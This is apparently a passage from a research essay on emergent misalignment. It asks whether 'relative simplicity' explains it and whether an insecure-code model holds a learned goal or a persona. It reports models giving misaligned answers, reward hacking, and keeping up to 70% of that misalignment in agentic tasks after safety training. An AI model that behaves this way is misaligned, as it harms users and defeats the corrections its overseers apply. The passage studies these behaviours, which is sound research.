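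Whether relative simplicity is an independent factor depends on what "independent" means. Researchers can measure it independently of the result, as Wichers and colleagues did when they tested their instructions before training, which avoids the circularity of calling whatever the model learned simple. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency only in models that had already learned each behaviour. A stronger test would use those measurements to predict which new datasets will cause broad misalignment.

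But pretraining data largely determine relative simplicity, so it is better to think of it as a step between those data and the learned behaviour. Changing relative simplicity would change the behaviour, and changing the pretraining data would change relative simplicity, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two is the real cause. By Strevens's standard, an explanation that stops at "the broad solution is simpler for this model" has the pretrained model in its framework, the background that is taken as given. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge the gap when they ask why language models consistently develop such an efficient representation of misalignment.

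### Is a character a learned goal?

The insecure-code model probably has a learned goal in a weak sense, since it reliably produces flawed code. Its broader misbehaviour is less like the reliable pursuit of one outcome, since it gives misaligned answers to about a fifth of the questions, with no obvious common outcome. Betley and colleagues call this behaviour "non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. They also found that the model usually still refuses explicitly harmful requests, which would be odd if its goal were to cause harm.

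Many researchers describe the broad trait as a character, or persona, that the model adopts. Betley and colleagues cite work that found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. A character is more general than a goal. A villain in a story may want money in one scene and revenge in another, and we can predict his manner more easily than his aims. The conditional results complicate this description, because the same model can have a helpful character in one context and a malicious one in another.

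Emergent misalignment is still relevant to learned goals, because it shows that training can produce one behaviour when others fit the same data. But the 20% is not the share of models that learned a bad goal. Whatever makes a character easy to adopt also may not make a goal easy to learn, because a pretrained model has already seen the character thousands of times in text, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn "go to the right-hand end" from reward.

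Tests in which a model must act over many steps come closer to measuring goals. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models further safety training on ordinary conversations. Misalignment disappeared from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tasks where the models acted as agents. Researchers could test whether these models have goals by offering them a choice between outcomes, such as a better score and harm to the user, and checking whether they keep choosing the same one when the obstacles change.
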